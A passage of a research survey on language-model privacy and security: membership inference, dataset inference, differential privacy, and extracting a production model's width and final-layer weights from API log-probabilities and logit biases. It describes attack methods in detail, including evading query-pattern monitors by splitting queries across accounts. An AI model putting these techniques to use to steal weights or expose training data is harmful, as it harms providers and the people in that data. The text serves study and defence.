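Liu and colleagues infer from this that Google keeps copies of these books to check outputs against. The notices show that Google has some form of reference text, though it might store only digital fingerprints of passages. They don't prove that the same copy was in the training data.

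If a company built its filter directly from the training data, every refusal would reveal that the blocked text was in that data. An outsider could get the model to repeat a candidate text and see whether the filter blocked it, which would be a far more reliable form of membership inference than judging from the model's ordinary behaviour. Hiding the reason for a refusal would make this harder, but an outsider could still learn from an answer that is always missing, as with the filter that deletes every list containing a secret number.

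A filter also leaves the memorized text in the model. Removing repeated documents from the training data helps somewhat, but Nasr and colleagues found that it only slightly reduced the total amount of text they could extract from Pythia. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single document, addresses memorization more directly.

### Searching 20 million conversations for copies

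The experiments above measure what a determined questioner can extract. Measuring how often copying happens in ordinary use requires a search through many real conversations. The copyright lawsuit brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft has led to such a search.

The Times asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations from a 23-month period, and OpenAI offered 20 million. As The Decoder reports, OpenAI objected that conversations can contain sensitive details such as addresses and passwords. It later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' works.

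Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. According to Mondaq (2026), OpenAI had to produce the entire sample. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that, in weighing users' privacy, the judges relied on the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and an existing court order protecting confidential material.

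The method reduces users' privacy because estimating how often copying occurs requires a sample that also includes harmless conversations. The plaintiffs therefore received millions of conversations that had nothing to do with their articles. OpenAI's proposal would have exposed fewer people, but the plaintiffs would have had to trust the company's search.

OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations (0.00012%), according to a PPC Land report on the company's request for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes an October brief in which OpenAI repeated the count.

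If the conversations are a random sample, the true rate, estimated from 24 cases, is between about one in 560,000 and one in 1.3 million, with 95% confidence. At the observed rate, a reviewer who read 100,000 conversations would have only about an 11% chance of finding a case, but a billion conversations would contain about 1,200.

The count also depends on what qualifies as copying. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports that Microsoft searched 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot assistant and found 59,545 that shared at least 16 words with the publishers' text, but only 24 responses that met a stricter test. Some of the 16-word matches may be quotations or stock phrases, while a test for exact copies misses close paraphrases.

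A model can have memorized a lot of text even if it rarely reproduces it in ordinary conversations. Most people don't ask a chatbot to recite an article, and a filter may block some of the copies. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced such a filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Comparing the two sets of logs could help show how much copying the filter prevents, although the model and its users may have changed between them.

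The publishers dispute the sample's reliability. In July 2026, they accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In their motion, The New York Times (2026) and the other publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. If any deleted logs contained more copying than the rest, the true rate would be higher than the rate in the sample, and the range calculated above would not account for that error.

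On 2 November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

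## Testing whether a document was in the training data

Most training documents never reappear in a model's outputs, but each one changes the model slightly, and an outsider may be able to detect the change. In genetics, *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that the slight changes each person makes to a group's averages can be added up to reveal whether that person was in the group. Studies of genetic disease had often published only such averages, for example how common a variant was at each of several hundred thousand positions in the genome, and researchers had assumed that these hid the individuals.

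Their test needs the person's own DNA profile and the averages for a comparable reference population. At each position j, it computes

D_j = |Y_j − Pop_j| − |Y_j − M_j|

Here Y_j is the frequency of a variant in the person, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because people have two copies of most of their DNA. M_j is its frequency in the group, and Pop_j is its frequency in the reference population. D_j is positive when the person resembles the group more than the population. The test averages D_j over all s positions and divides the result by its standard error, SD(D)/√s.

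Suppose a genetic variant has a frequency of 50% in a population, and a person with two copies joins a group of 1,000. The variant's frequency in the group rises by about 0.05 percentage points. By chance, the frequency in a group of that size typically differs from the population's by about 1.1 points, so this position provides almost no evidence of whether the person is in the group. Over 25,000 independent positions of this kind, the combined shift is about seven standard errors.

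Homer and colleagues also mixed real DNA from more than 200 people. The test identified everyone in these mixtures, including people who had contributed only about 0.2% of the DNA, with no false positives. It worked as well with 50,000 DNA positions as with 500,000. But the reference population must have similar ancestry to the group and the person being tested. Otherwise, the person may resemble the group because of shared ancestry, even if they don't belong to it.

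### The likelihood-ratio attack

Membership inference applies the same idea to a trained model. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to choose either a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker receives the record, queries the model and guesses whether the record was in the training data.

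The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which for a language model is the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens. Training lowers the loss on training documents, so the attacker guesses that a document was in the training data if its loss is low. However, some documents have a low loss because they are easy to predict. A language model will give the alphabet a high probability whether or not a particular page containing it was in the training data.

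The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) corrects for this by measuring how difficult each record is:

1. The attacker trains many reference models, also called shadow models, on random subsets of similar data. Half of them train on the record in question and half do not.
2. The attacker computes each reference model's score for the record, then fits one normal distribution to the scores of models that trained on it and another to the scores of those that did not.
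3. The attacker computes the target model's score and compares its probability under the two distributions:

Λ = p(score | μ_in, σ_in²) / p(score | μ_out, σ_out²)

For image classifiers, the score is log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. A high Λ suggests that the record was in the training data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate finds more members than one based on the exact likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces the whole model to one score and assumes normal distributions.

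An offline version takes less compute. It uses only reference models trained without the record, and measures how unusual the target model's score would be among their scores. The attacker can train these reference models before knowing which records to test.

Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA with 256 reference models on a classifier of small photographs. LiRA's accuracy was 63.8%, not much higher than the simple loss attack's 59.4%. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training images, while the loss attack identified essentially none. The loss attack was least accurate on the images it ranked most likely to be in the training set. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were training images.

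Accuracy averages over all records, so it can hide whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses about the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first can expose anyone reliably. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. Many studies instead report the AUC, the probability that a random training-set member scores higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. Like accuracy, the AUC includes performance at false positive rates too high for any practical accusation.

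### Near-chance results on large language models

Training hundreds of copies of a large language model is too expensive for most researchers, so most attacks on these models don't require it. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five such attacks on Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a public text collection. On the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.513. The best attack, which subtracts the loss of another published model, reached 0.558. Attacks had an AUC above 0.6 only on computer code from GitHub.

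Duan and colleagues give two main reasons why membership in the training data is hard to detect. First, language models train on enormous collections and usually see each text about once, so a single document has little influence. Attacks worked better on models that had trained on the same data several times. Second, texts share phrases, which blurs the boundary between documents in the training data (members) and those outside it (non-members). On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in held-out GitHub code. Changing a few tokens of a training document was also enough to make the attacks classify it as a non-member.

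To test whether a stronger attack would succeed, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and the largest training sets contained 50 million texts. LiRA, with 128 reference models per attack, clearly beat guessing, but the AUC ranged only from 0.547 to 0.699 when the models saw each text once and trained on the amount of data considered optimal for their size. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 made almost no difference. Training one model on its data ten times raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

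For one model, Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members of the training data. Of these, 713 were members and 287 were not, while random picks would have included about 500 members. Detecting a text was much easier than extracting it. Extracting even the easiest member would have taken over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) provides a cleaner test by using versions of models saved partway through training. It compares texts used before that point with texts scheduled for later, which come from the same distribution because developers shuffle the data first. None of six attacks did significantly better than chance on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, the standard error of each AUC was about 0.013, so the test could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.52.

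*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found more signal in OLMo 2 models. The researchers compared 18 attacks on members and non-members with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and text quality. The best attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other kinds of text. Results improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters, but not between 13 billion and 32 billion. The researchers did not match the texts for predictability, which can itself affect the scores.

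### Pooling thousands of documents

An attack that is nearly useless on one document can work on a large collection. Take an attack with an AUC of 0.52. If the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions with the same spread, members score higher on average by

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.52) ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. The best guess about one document, with members and non-members equally likely, would be right only 51.4% of the time. But the average score of n documents has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations. With 5,000 documents that is 0.014, so the shift of 0.07 is about five standard errors.

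This calculation assumes that the tester already knows the average score of non-members. If they have to estimate it from a sample of equal size, the uncertainty in both averages counts:

| Documents tested | Shift in standard errors, non-member average known | Shift in standard errors, equal number of non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
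| 10,000 | 7.1 | 5.0 |

Chance alone would produce a shift of 5.0 standard errors less than once in three million tests, and one of 3.5 about once in 5,000.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) turns pooling into a procedure for copyright disputes. In its example, a writer suspects that a company trained a model on published chapters of a book. The writer gives a neutral arbiter those chapters and comparable drafts that nobody else has seen. The arbiter computes 52 membership scores for every text and uses half the texts to learn which scores separate the two groups. A t-test on the other half then checks whether the combined score differs between the chapters and the drafts. The test needs fresh texts because a combination of 52 scores can separate the texts it was fitted to by chance alone.

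Maini and colleagues tried this on all 20 parts of the Pile, with up to 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts from each. Every comparison between training and held-out texts gave a p-value below 0.1, and many were around 10⁻³⁰ or lower. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. Comparing held-out texts with other held-out texts produced no false positives. However, a threshold of 0.1 is lenient, since a valid test would wrongly flag one innocent developer in ten.

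The arbiter also needs access to the model's loss, and few writers have many suitable drafts. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that the source of the texts may no longer be available, in which case nobody can collect more for comparison.

### Success without detecting training

All these tests depend on members and non-members being alike in every other way. If they differ in date, topic or style, a test may detect that difference instead of membership in the training data.

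WikiMIA, a widely used test collection, takes its members from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. The best published attack found 43.2% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a simple classifier on the words in the texts, without using any language model, and it found 94.7% of the members. Checking only the dates mentioned in each text found 52.3%.

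Das and colleagues beat the published attacks in this way on all eight collections they examined. One collection compared scientific papers written only a month apart, in February and March 2023, but the March papers were about 25 times more likely to mention GPT-4 or contain a marker from a conference template. The blind classifier found 2.7% of the members in this collection at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly more than the 2.5% found by the best published attack.

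A blind classifier's success shows only that an attack could have relied on such clues. Maini and colleagues tested whether an attack did rely on them. They kept WikiMIA's newer pages as non-members and replaced the supposed members with older Wikipedia texts that the models had never trained on. A leading attack still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.7.

Pooling makes the problem worse because more documents reduce random error but not bias. If differences in style alone shift the scores by 0.07 standard deviations, 5,000 documents will again produce a shift of five standard errors, even if the model never saw any of them.

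This could also affect some of Maini and colleagues' own results. With 1,000 texts in each group, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.64, well above what Duan and colleagues found for most of the Pile. The combined score may be better than any single one. But Wang and colleagues note that some Pythia models were trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, while the held-out texts had not been deduplicated. Maini and colleagues checked for false alarms by comparing held-out texts with each other, which could not reveal a difference between them and the training texts.

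Researchers can run a blind classifier as a check before they try an attack. Blind classifiers did no better than chance on the collections of Wang and colleagues and of Shi and colleagues. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the attacks' AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. If a blind classifier fails, that is reassuring, but it rules out only the differences the classifier can detect.

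### Canaries and coin flips

An author or developer who prepares before training can avoid the problem by choosing at random which text to publish or train on. One way is to plant a canary, a text inserted so that someone can later test for it. Suppose an author generates 1,000 random strings of the same kind, picks one at random and publishes only that one. If a model never trained on it, the published string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the highest score, the same as every other string. Date and style can't explain a top score, because the author chose the string at random.

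Several canaries can provide stronger evidence than one. The author could write 100 pairs of similar texts and flip a coin to decide which text in each pair to publish. If the model was not trained on the published texts, they should score higher in about 50 pairs, and chance would produce 65 or more about 0.2% of the time. Developers can also use canaries to check their own privacy protections. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) describes such a check on Google's Gemma 2, using tokens that did not occur in the rest of the fine-tuning data.

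Canaries can't be added to a model that has finished training, and a developer who cleans the data may delete canaries that look like nonsense. Natural-looking text is more likely to survive cleaning, but it may leave a different trace from a random string.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) applied the coin flip to real documents in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B. The Allen Institute for AI had published the original model and the exact order of its training data. The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and predictability, then replaced some of the original text with one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip. They used the published model for comparison, since it had been trained on the same data except for these replacements.

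The main analysis covered 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one document from each pair inserted into the training data once. Training on a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2.2% on average, relative to its partner. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

This still wasn't enough to identify single documents reliably. Comparing the model with its twin gave an AUC of 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% the test found only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If one candidate in 500 had been inserted, more than 99% of the documents the test flagged would be false positives. However, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the insertions at a false positive rate of 5%. An attack with an AUC of 0.52 would need about 2,500 documents of each kind to do as well.

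The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the comparison model. No outsider would have an exact twin, but a copy trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well, requiring 14 pairs. Using a version of the model saved before this stage of training required 87. Without a comparison model, the simple loss attack had an AUC of 0.519, very close to the AUC in the worked example.

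With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers from arXiv. In a smaller experiment, repetition made arXiv papers easier to detect. The test detected 6% of papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. Later training as a chat assistant left 89% of the average effect in place.

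Inserting artificial texts, which included random tokens and shuffled text, had on average more than twice the effect of inserting real documents. However, the artificial texts' scores varied so much between training runs that the AUC was only 0.645. An author who plants random strings as canaries may therefore need many of them.

Banaei and colleagues also measured how much related documents can distort a test's result. Training on some arXiv papers made the tokens of other, unused arXiv papers about 4.3% more probable relative to the twin. Adding a paper itself to the training data raised the probability by only another 2.3%. When the researchers compared 13 unused arXiv papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. The comparison documents therefore have to be of the same kind as the documents being tested,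 just as the comparison group in the DNA test has to match in ancestry.

### Differential privacy

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, since a better one might succeed. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits every possible test. A training method satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

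P(result in S, trained on D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, trained on D′) + δ

Let D contain the record and D′ lack it, and let S be all the models for which a tester would answer "member". The probability on the left is then the tester's true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The number δ is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. Ignoring it, a tester who accepts a false positive rate of 1% faces these limits:

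| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% |
| 5 | 148 | no limit |

The limit holds however skilled the tester is and however much computing power they use, even if they know every other record in the dataset.

Apart from the allowance δ, e^ε caps the likelihood ratio. When a developer releases several results computed from the same data, the caps multiply and the ε values add. Ten releases with an ε of 0.5 each have a total ε of 5, which no longer limits a tester at a false positive rate of 1%.

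Simple addition gives the worst case, in which every release points as strongly as possible in the same direction. Random noise makes that unlikely. Allowing an extra failure probability δ′, the total for k releases with the same ε is at most

ε √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

For 10,000 releases with an ε of 0.01 each, simple addition gives a total ε of 100, while this formula gives about 6.3 if δ′ is one in a million. When ε is small, the total at first grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases, so a hundred times as many releases make it about ten times as large.

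What counts as a release depends on where the developer adds the noise. In private training, the developer adds it while the model learns, and the release is the finished model. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can contribute to a parameter update, then adds random noise to the combined update. The privacy guarantee covers the model's parameters, so the developer can publish them. The model's answers depend on the training data only through those parameters, so users can ask any number of questions without weakening the guarantee.

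Private answering adds noise to each answer and leaves the model unchanged. Each answer uses up some of the privacy allowance, so the operator must eventually stop answering or accept a weaker guarantee. DP-Fusion, the method for protecting sensitive words in a model's context, also has a guarantee that weakens with every token. Private training does not protect secrets in the context, because they reach the model only after training.

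### VaultGemma and the cost of private training

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model trained with differential privacy from the start. Adding privacy only during fine-tuning would leave the original training data unprotected. The guarantee covers all 100,000 training steps together, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A test with a 1% false positive rate can therefore detect at most about 7.4% of the protected units of text.

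The model performed much worse than Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size without this protection:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social reasoning (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

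Google's researchers judge VaultGemma comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Private training may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and training data. The largest relative loss is on factual questions. This fits the method, because private training limits the influence of each training example, and learning a fact that appears in only a few documents depends on that influence.

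The researchers also ran the usual 50-token memorisation test on about a million training samples. They found no exact or near-exact copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had produced some.

VaultGemma's guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may be only part of a document. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For text spread over several sequences, the ε values add up. Two sequences have a total ε of 4, which allows a true positive rate of up to 55% at a false positive rate of 1%, and three have a total of 6, which sets almost no limit. The guarantee therefore can't rule out dataset inference on a writer's collected works, although the noise added during training may still make such a test much harder. Google's researchers did not report trying one.

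## Part of a production model's weights computed from API answers

Companies that keep a model's weights (its parameters) private usually let customers query the model through an API, an interface for programs. The API returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. In 2024, two research groups independently showed that someone with enough of these answers can work out the model's internal width. One group also computed the weights of a whole layer in two OpenAI models.

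Florian Tramèr and colleagues had already computed models hosted by BigML and Amazon from their answers in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). The simplest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability p. Since log(p/(1−p)) recovers the total, each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with 20 inputs has 21 unknowns, so 21 suitable answers determine it. When a service returned only the predicted category, attackers needed other methods, which took up to 100 times as many queries, according to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017).

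Later attacks recovered small neural networks by changing an input slightly and measuring how the output changed. Language models take discrete tokens as input, which an attacker can't change slightly, and their layers are far more complicated. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore started from the final layer instead of the input.

### Why the logits form a table of limited rank

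Before a language model chooses a token, it condenses the context into a hidden vector, a list of h numbers. The final layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row of h weights for each token in the vocabulary, to produce one logit per token. In a Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an h of 4,096, 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits, so the logits can't vary independently.

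A toy model with five tokens and two hidden dimensions shows the consequence. Its rows of weights are (1, 0) for token A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C, (2, −1) for D and (−1, 2) for E. Three prompts give these logits:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| 3 | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 7 | −5 |

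The attacker sees only the logits, but can work out that the third row is twice the first minus the second. The row from any further prompt will also be a mixture of the first two, because every hidden vector is a mixture of (2, 1) and (1, 3). The table's rank is the number of rows needed to build all the others, which here is two. In general, the rank can't exceed h, and it reaches h once the attacker has used enough varied prompts.

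No single row is enough to determine the number of hidden dimensions, and the first two rows together fit a model with two, three, four or five. The third row is a mixture of the first two, which would almost certainly not happen with more than two hidden dimensions, so the model almost certainly has two.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact mixture. The attacker instead uses singular value decomposition, which splits the table into independent patterns and gives each one's strength, or singular value. For the toy table, these values are 10.3, 7.5 and 0. In a real table, the values after the first h are tiny rather than zero, so the attacker finds h by looking for the sharpest drop.

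For Pythia 1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the drop appears only after more than 2,048 prompts. After 2,000 prompts the attacker knows only that the width is at least 2,000, but about a hundred more reveal it almost exactly. In the 50/51% example, confidence grew gradually instead. Carlini and colleagues found the width to within one for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 hidden dimensions but uses only 757 of them at its usual numerical precision.

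The same table also gives the weights, up to a change of coordinates. In the toy model, the attacker can take each token's logits for the first two prompts as its weights:

| Token | True weights | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 3) |
| C | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |
| D | (2, −1) | (3, −1) |
| E | (−1, 2) | (0, 5) |

The numbers differ, but the relations between tokens are the same. In both columns, C equals A plus B, and D equals twice A minus B. The recovered matrix is W·G, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix. Singular value decomposition gives coordinates that are less sensitive to rounding, but it does not determine G. A different model with final weights W·G and hidden vectors multiplied by the inverse of G would give exactly the same logits, so the two could not be told apart from any number of answers.

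### Reading every logit through five probabilities

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities (logarithms of probabilities) for the five most likely tokens, rather than logits. But it let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens by a bias of up to 100, for example to stop a model from using certain words.

The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to the token R that was already the most likely. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token, so the differences between tokens survive:

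z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Here z is a logit, y is a reported log-probability and B is the bias added to token i. Each query gives four logits relative to R's logit, so 25,000 queries cover a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens for one prompt. Finding only the width takes fewer queries, because it requires logits for slightly more than h tokens instead of the full vocabulary.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers attacked five models that were available on 1 January 2024:

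| Model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers computed the full layer only for ada and babbage. After they found the matrix G that best aligned the recovered weights with the true ones, the typical error was at most 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models. The researchers then deleted the data.

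In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, the second group, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values of these outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, suggesting a width in that range. Because developers usually choose powers of two, the group guessed that the true width was 4,096 and that about 500 corrupted outputs had inflated the estimate. They then inferred that the model had about seven billion active parameters, because models of that width usually do. These findings are much weaker than the confirmed widths because each step relies on what is customary.

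### How far one layer is from a whole model

In LLaMA 7B, the final layer has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the model. In the 65-billion-parameter version, it has about 0.4%. The attack reveals nothing about the weights in the earlier layers, which turn the context into a hidden vector. Because those layers are nonlinear, their outputs don't obey the simple rank rule, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them. Nobody can run the model without those layers. Training another model on its answers would be a better way to get its capabilities, and getting its complete weights would require taking them from the server.

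An attacker can reduce the remaining uncertainty about G, but this is difficult. Most language models rescale hidden vectors to a fixed length just before the final layer, so the vectors lie on a sphere. The final layer stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid. An attacker who finds the ellipsoid's exact shape knows W up to a rotation, which roughly halves the number of unknowns in G.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found the ellipsoid of a model with one million parameters and a width (h) of 64. Their method needs about h²/2 prompts, compared with about h for the original attack. They estimated that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. Their implementation would then take thousands of years to calculate the ellipsoid of the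 70-billion-parameter model.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest using this difficulty to authenticate outputs. A trusted third party that knows the ellipsoid could check whether a disputed set of probabilities came from a company's model, and an outsider could not easily forge such a set. In their 2024 paper, they propose a similar use for the rank structure. If a model's logits change but still fit the same h-dimensional pattern, the company has probably changed a hidden instruction or part of the model other than the final layer. Because customers could detect unannounced changes this way, they argued that the benefits of leaving the leak open outweighed the harm to providers.

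### Changing what every answer contains

Inspecting each output separately could not have caught the attack, because the weights could be computed only by combining thousands of answers. Each answer consisted of a token and a few correct probabilities, with no forbidden text, and an honest customer could have received the same answer.

The requests formed a pattern because the attacker repeated each prompt many times with different biases. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of biased queries for each prompt. But an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, so the provider would have to track all users' prompts together, which creates its own privacy risks. They also noted that attackers can often evade systems that look for suspicious query patterns.

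Adding noise to the logits can protect the weights, but it makes the logits less useful to everyone. Ordinary rounding doesn't add enough noise, and storing the weights of LLaMA 7B with 4 bits each instead of 16 had no meaningful effect on the attack. A provider could also mislead the attacker by adding weak, random dimensions to the final layer. The researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

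OpenAI instead changed its API so that biases no longer affected the reported log-probabilities, and Google also modified its API. OpenAI's change applied to every answer, so the company did not have to identify attackers, and attackers gained nothing by splitting their queries among accounts.

After the change, the attack needed more queries but was still possible. A bias still influences which token the model picks, so an attacker can adjust the biases until one token just overtakes another, which reveals the gap between their logits. If the attacker can bias 300 tokens at a time, each answer identifies one of about 300 possibilities and so provides at most 8.2 bits of information. Measuring a logit to 18 binary places within a range of 100 takes about 25 bits, so it requires at least three answers. The researchers' best method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a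 query when they could see log-probabilities.

Removing biases altogether would have stopped all of these attacks, but customers use them to control what a model writes. Carlini and colleagues suggested letting customers ban tokens instead, but bans can also leak information about the weights. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) point out that someone can obtain the full ranking of the vocabulary by repeatedly asking for the most likely token and then banning it. With 65,536 rankings from the small model Pythia 70M, they recovered an approximation of the final layer without seeing any probabilities. The approximation was too coarse to reproduce the exact set of rankings that the model can produce. Showing only the top of each ranking prevents even this approximate recovery, and a strict limit on the number of banned tokens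 should have the same effect.

### What the interfaces of 2026 still reveal

Providers now differ in whether their APIs return log-probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still did. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) notes that APIs that return probabilities typically do so for at most 20 tokens. Hiding probabilities also protects users' inputs. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits could be used to predict, better than chance, details of an input that the question had not asked about.

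Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, tested what an attacker can still learn when an API accepts no biases and returns only the log-probability of the token the model writes. The attacker sees a token's log-probability only when the model happens to write that token. To make many different tokens likely, they used 20,000 nonsense prompts of five characters each, set the model's randomness high, and drew up to a million samples per prompt. They then kept a set of prompts and tokens for which they had every log-probability, and looked for the drop in that table.

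The estimated width was off by 23% on average across 32 open models. It was exactly right for four and within 10% for twelve. Reaching an error of 30% or less took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the original attack, typically about 400 billion, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million. The 2024 attack had found the exact width of a GPT-3.5 model for a few hundred dollars. The newer method does not recover the final layer's weights, and Ellis and colleagues did not try it on commercial APIs.

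The researchers also measured how long each model took to respond to prompts of different lengths. Deeper models take longer, so the researchers could use response times and the width to estimate the number of layers and the total number of parameters. For models with at least three billion parameters, these estimates were off by about 50% on average, even when the researchers supplied the true width. The estimates also depend on comparisons with known models, and the researchers have not tested them across varied server setups.

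If an API returns only text, an attacker can still estimate probabilities by counting how often each token appears, as *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes. The counts are good enough to rank likely continuations, but they are imprecise. Estimating a token probability of 1% to within 1% of its value takes about a million samples. The 2024 attack recovered logits to about 23 bits, and counting would need far more samples to match that precision.

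A model's text output alone can also give a rough idea of its size, because larger models memorize more. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses this to estimate minimum sizes for 21 closed models, including 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 217 billion for GPT-5.3. Outsiders can't check these figures because the companies keep the true sizes private. Restricting access to logits would not prevent such estimates, since they rely on what the model has memorized.

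## Distillation campaigns spread over thousands of accounts

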